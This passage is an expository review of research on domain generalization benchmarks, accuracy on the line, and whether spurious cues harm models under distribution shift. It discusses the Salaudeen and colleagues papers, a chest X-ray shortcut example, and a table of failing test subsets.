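$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{same}}) \approx a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}), \qquad a > 0,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of $\Phi$, stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. If models improved mainly by exploiting cues that later fail, better models should do worse after the shift. They usually do better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that carefully tuned ERM holds its own against methods designed for shifted data, which would be surprising if spurious cues were doing great harm there.

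### The reply from accuracy on the line's critics

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, a 2025 journal paper also presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that on most leading benchmarks the shift between training and test data does not make spurious cues harmful, so a model can rely on them without losing accuracy. An earlier workshop version, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that in a useful test the shift must reverse the correlation between cue and label or make the cue much less informative.

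A shift can weaken a correlation considerably and still leave models that use it more accurate than models that ignore it. Suppose a network recognises the core feature in 90 percent of images and relies on the cue in the other 10 percent. If it guessed in those cases instead, it would be right on 95 percent of all images. When the cue agrees with the label 95 percent of the time, using it raises accuracy to 99.5 percent. At a new site where the cue agrees only 70 percent of the time, accuracy is still 97 percent. The cue lowers accuracy only when agreement falls below half. At 30 percent agreement, for instance, accuracy is 93 percent.

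Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network that learned to detect a collapsed lung from X-rays, many of which showed the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such a network may miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A test at a new hospital that also X-rays mostly treated patients would not reveal the problem. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for events that change a correlation in the real world, such as a pandemic, and building tests around them.

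Their argument about what the benchmarks can test is sound, but it doesn't show how common the harm is. If spurious cues remain useful in most of the natural shifts researchers have collected, the collections may be badly designed, or harmful reversals may be rare. Excluding every dataset with accuracy on the line also excludes the evidence for the second explanation. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) points out that WILDS found substantial gaps on natural shifts even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks. But those gaps include the effects of new cameras and hospitals, so they don't show that spurious cues are the cause.

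The second paper, *Aggregation hides out of distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations*, examines subsets of the shifted test sets. Salaudeen and colleagues trained hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. A search program then picked a subset of a given size on which accuracy fell as much as possible as accuracy on ordinary data rose. To guard against chance patterns, they measured the result on models not used in the search. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower between the two accuracies.

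| Dataset | Shifted test examples | Largest failing subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon (tumours), hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in four artistic styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

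On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so difficulty or random label errors alone do not explain the reversal. The reversal persisted, though with a different strength, when the models used to find the subset and those used to check it had entirely different architectures. These controls make a good case that averages hide systematic failures. The published abstract says the rising line "can be an artifact" of averaging, which is more cautious than the preprint's "often".

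The failures don't by themselves show spurious correlations, because the search could choose examples for any reason that made better models fail. The held-out models were scored on the same examples, so nobody knows how well the pattern carries over to new ones. When Salaudeen and colleagues had language and vision models describe the subsets, the descriptions were inconsistent. Only the X-rays had detailed records to compare. In the X-ray subset, 68 percent of patients had certain conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61 percent overall, and the mix of sexes and races also differed.

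The reversed pattern in CivilComments could have a simpler cause than a shortcut. Most comments are harmless, so a model that flags fewer comments can gain average accuracy while missing more toxic ones. A subset with many toxic comments could then show the reversed pattern even if no model used identity mentions. This cause is ruled out for the X-rays, because each label's share was almost the same in the subset as in the full test set. The same comparison for CivilComments would show how much of its 47 percent comes from models flagging too few comments, which is a problem of rare classes, and how much comes from a shortcut.

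Salaudeen and colleagues also answer the objection that a correlation which holds on average is not really spurious. If occupation and gender are linked nearly everywhere, a model that exploits the link will look robust on any broad test but keep failing people who do not fit the pattern. This is a strong reply about who is harmed, but it does not show how many tasks contain such a link. Estimating that would require a sample of tasks that researchers chose before looking at any model's errors, and none of the datasets compared here comes from such a sample.
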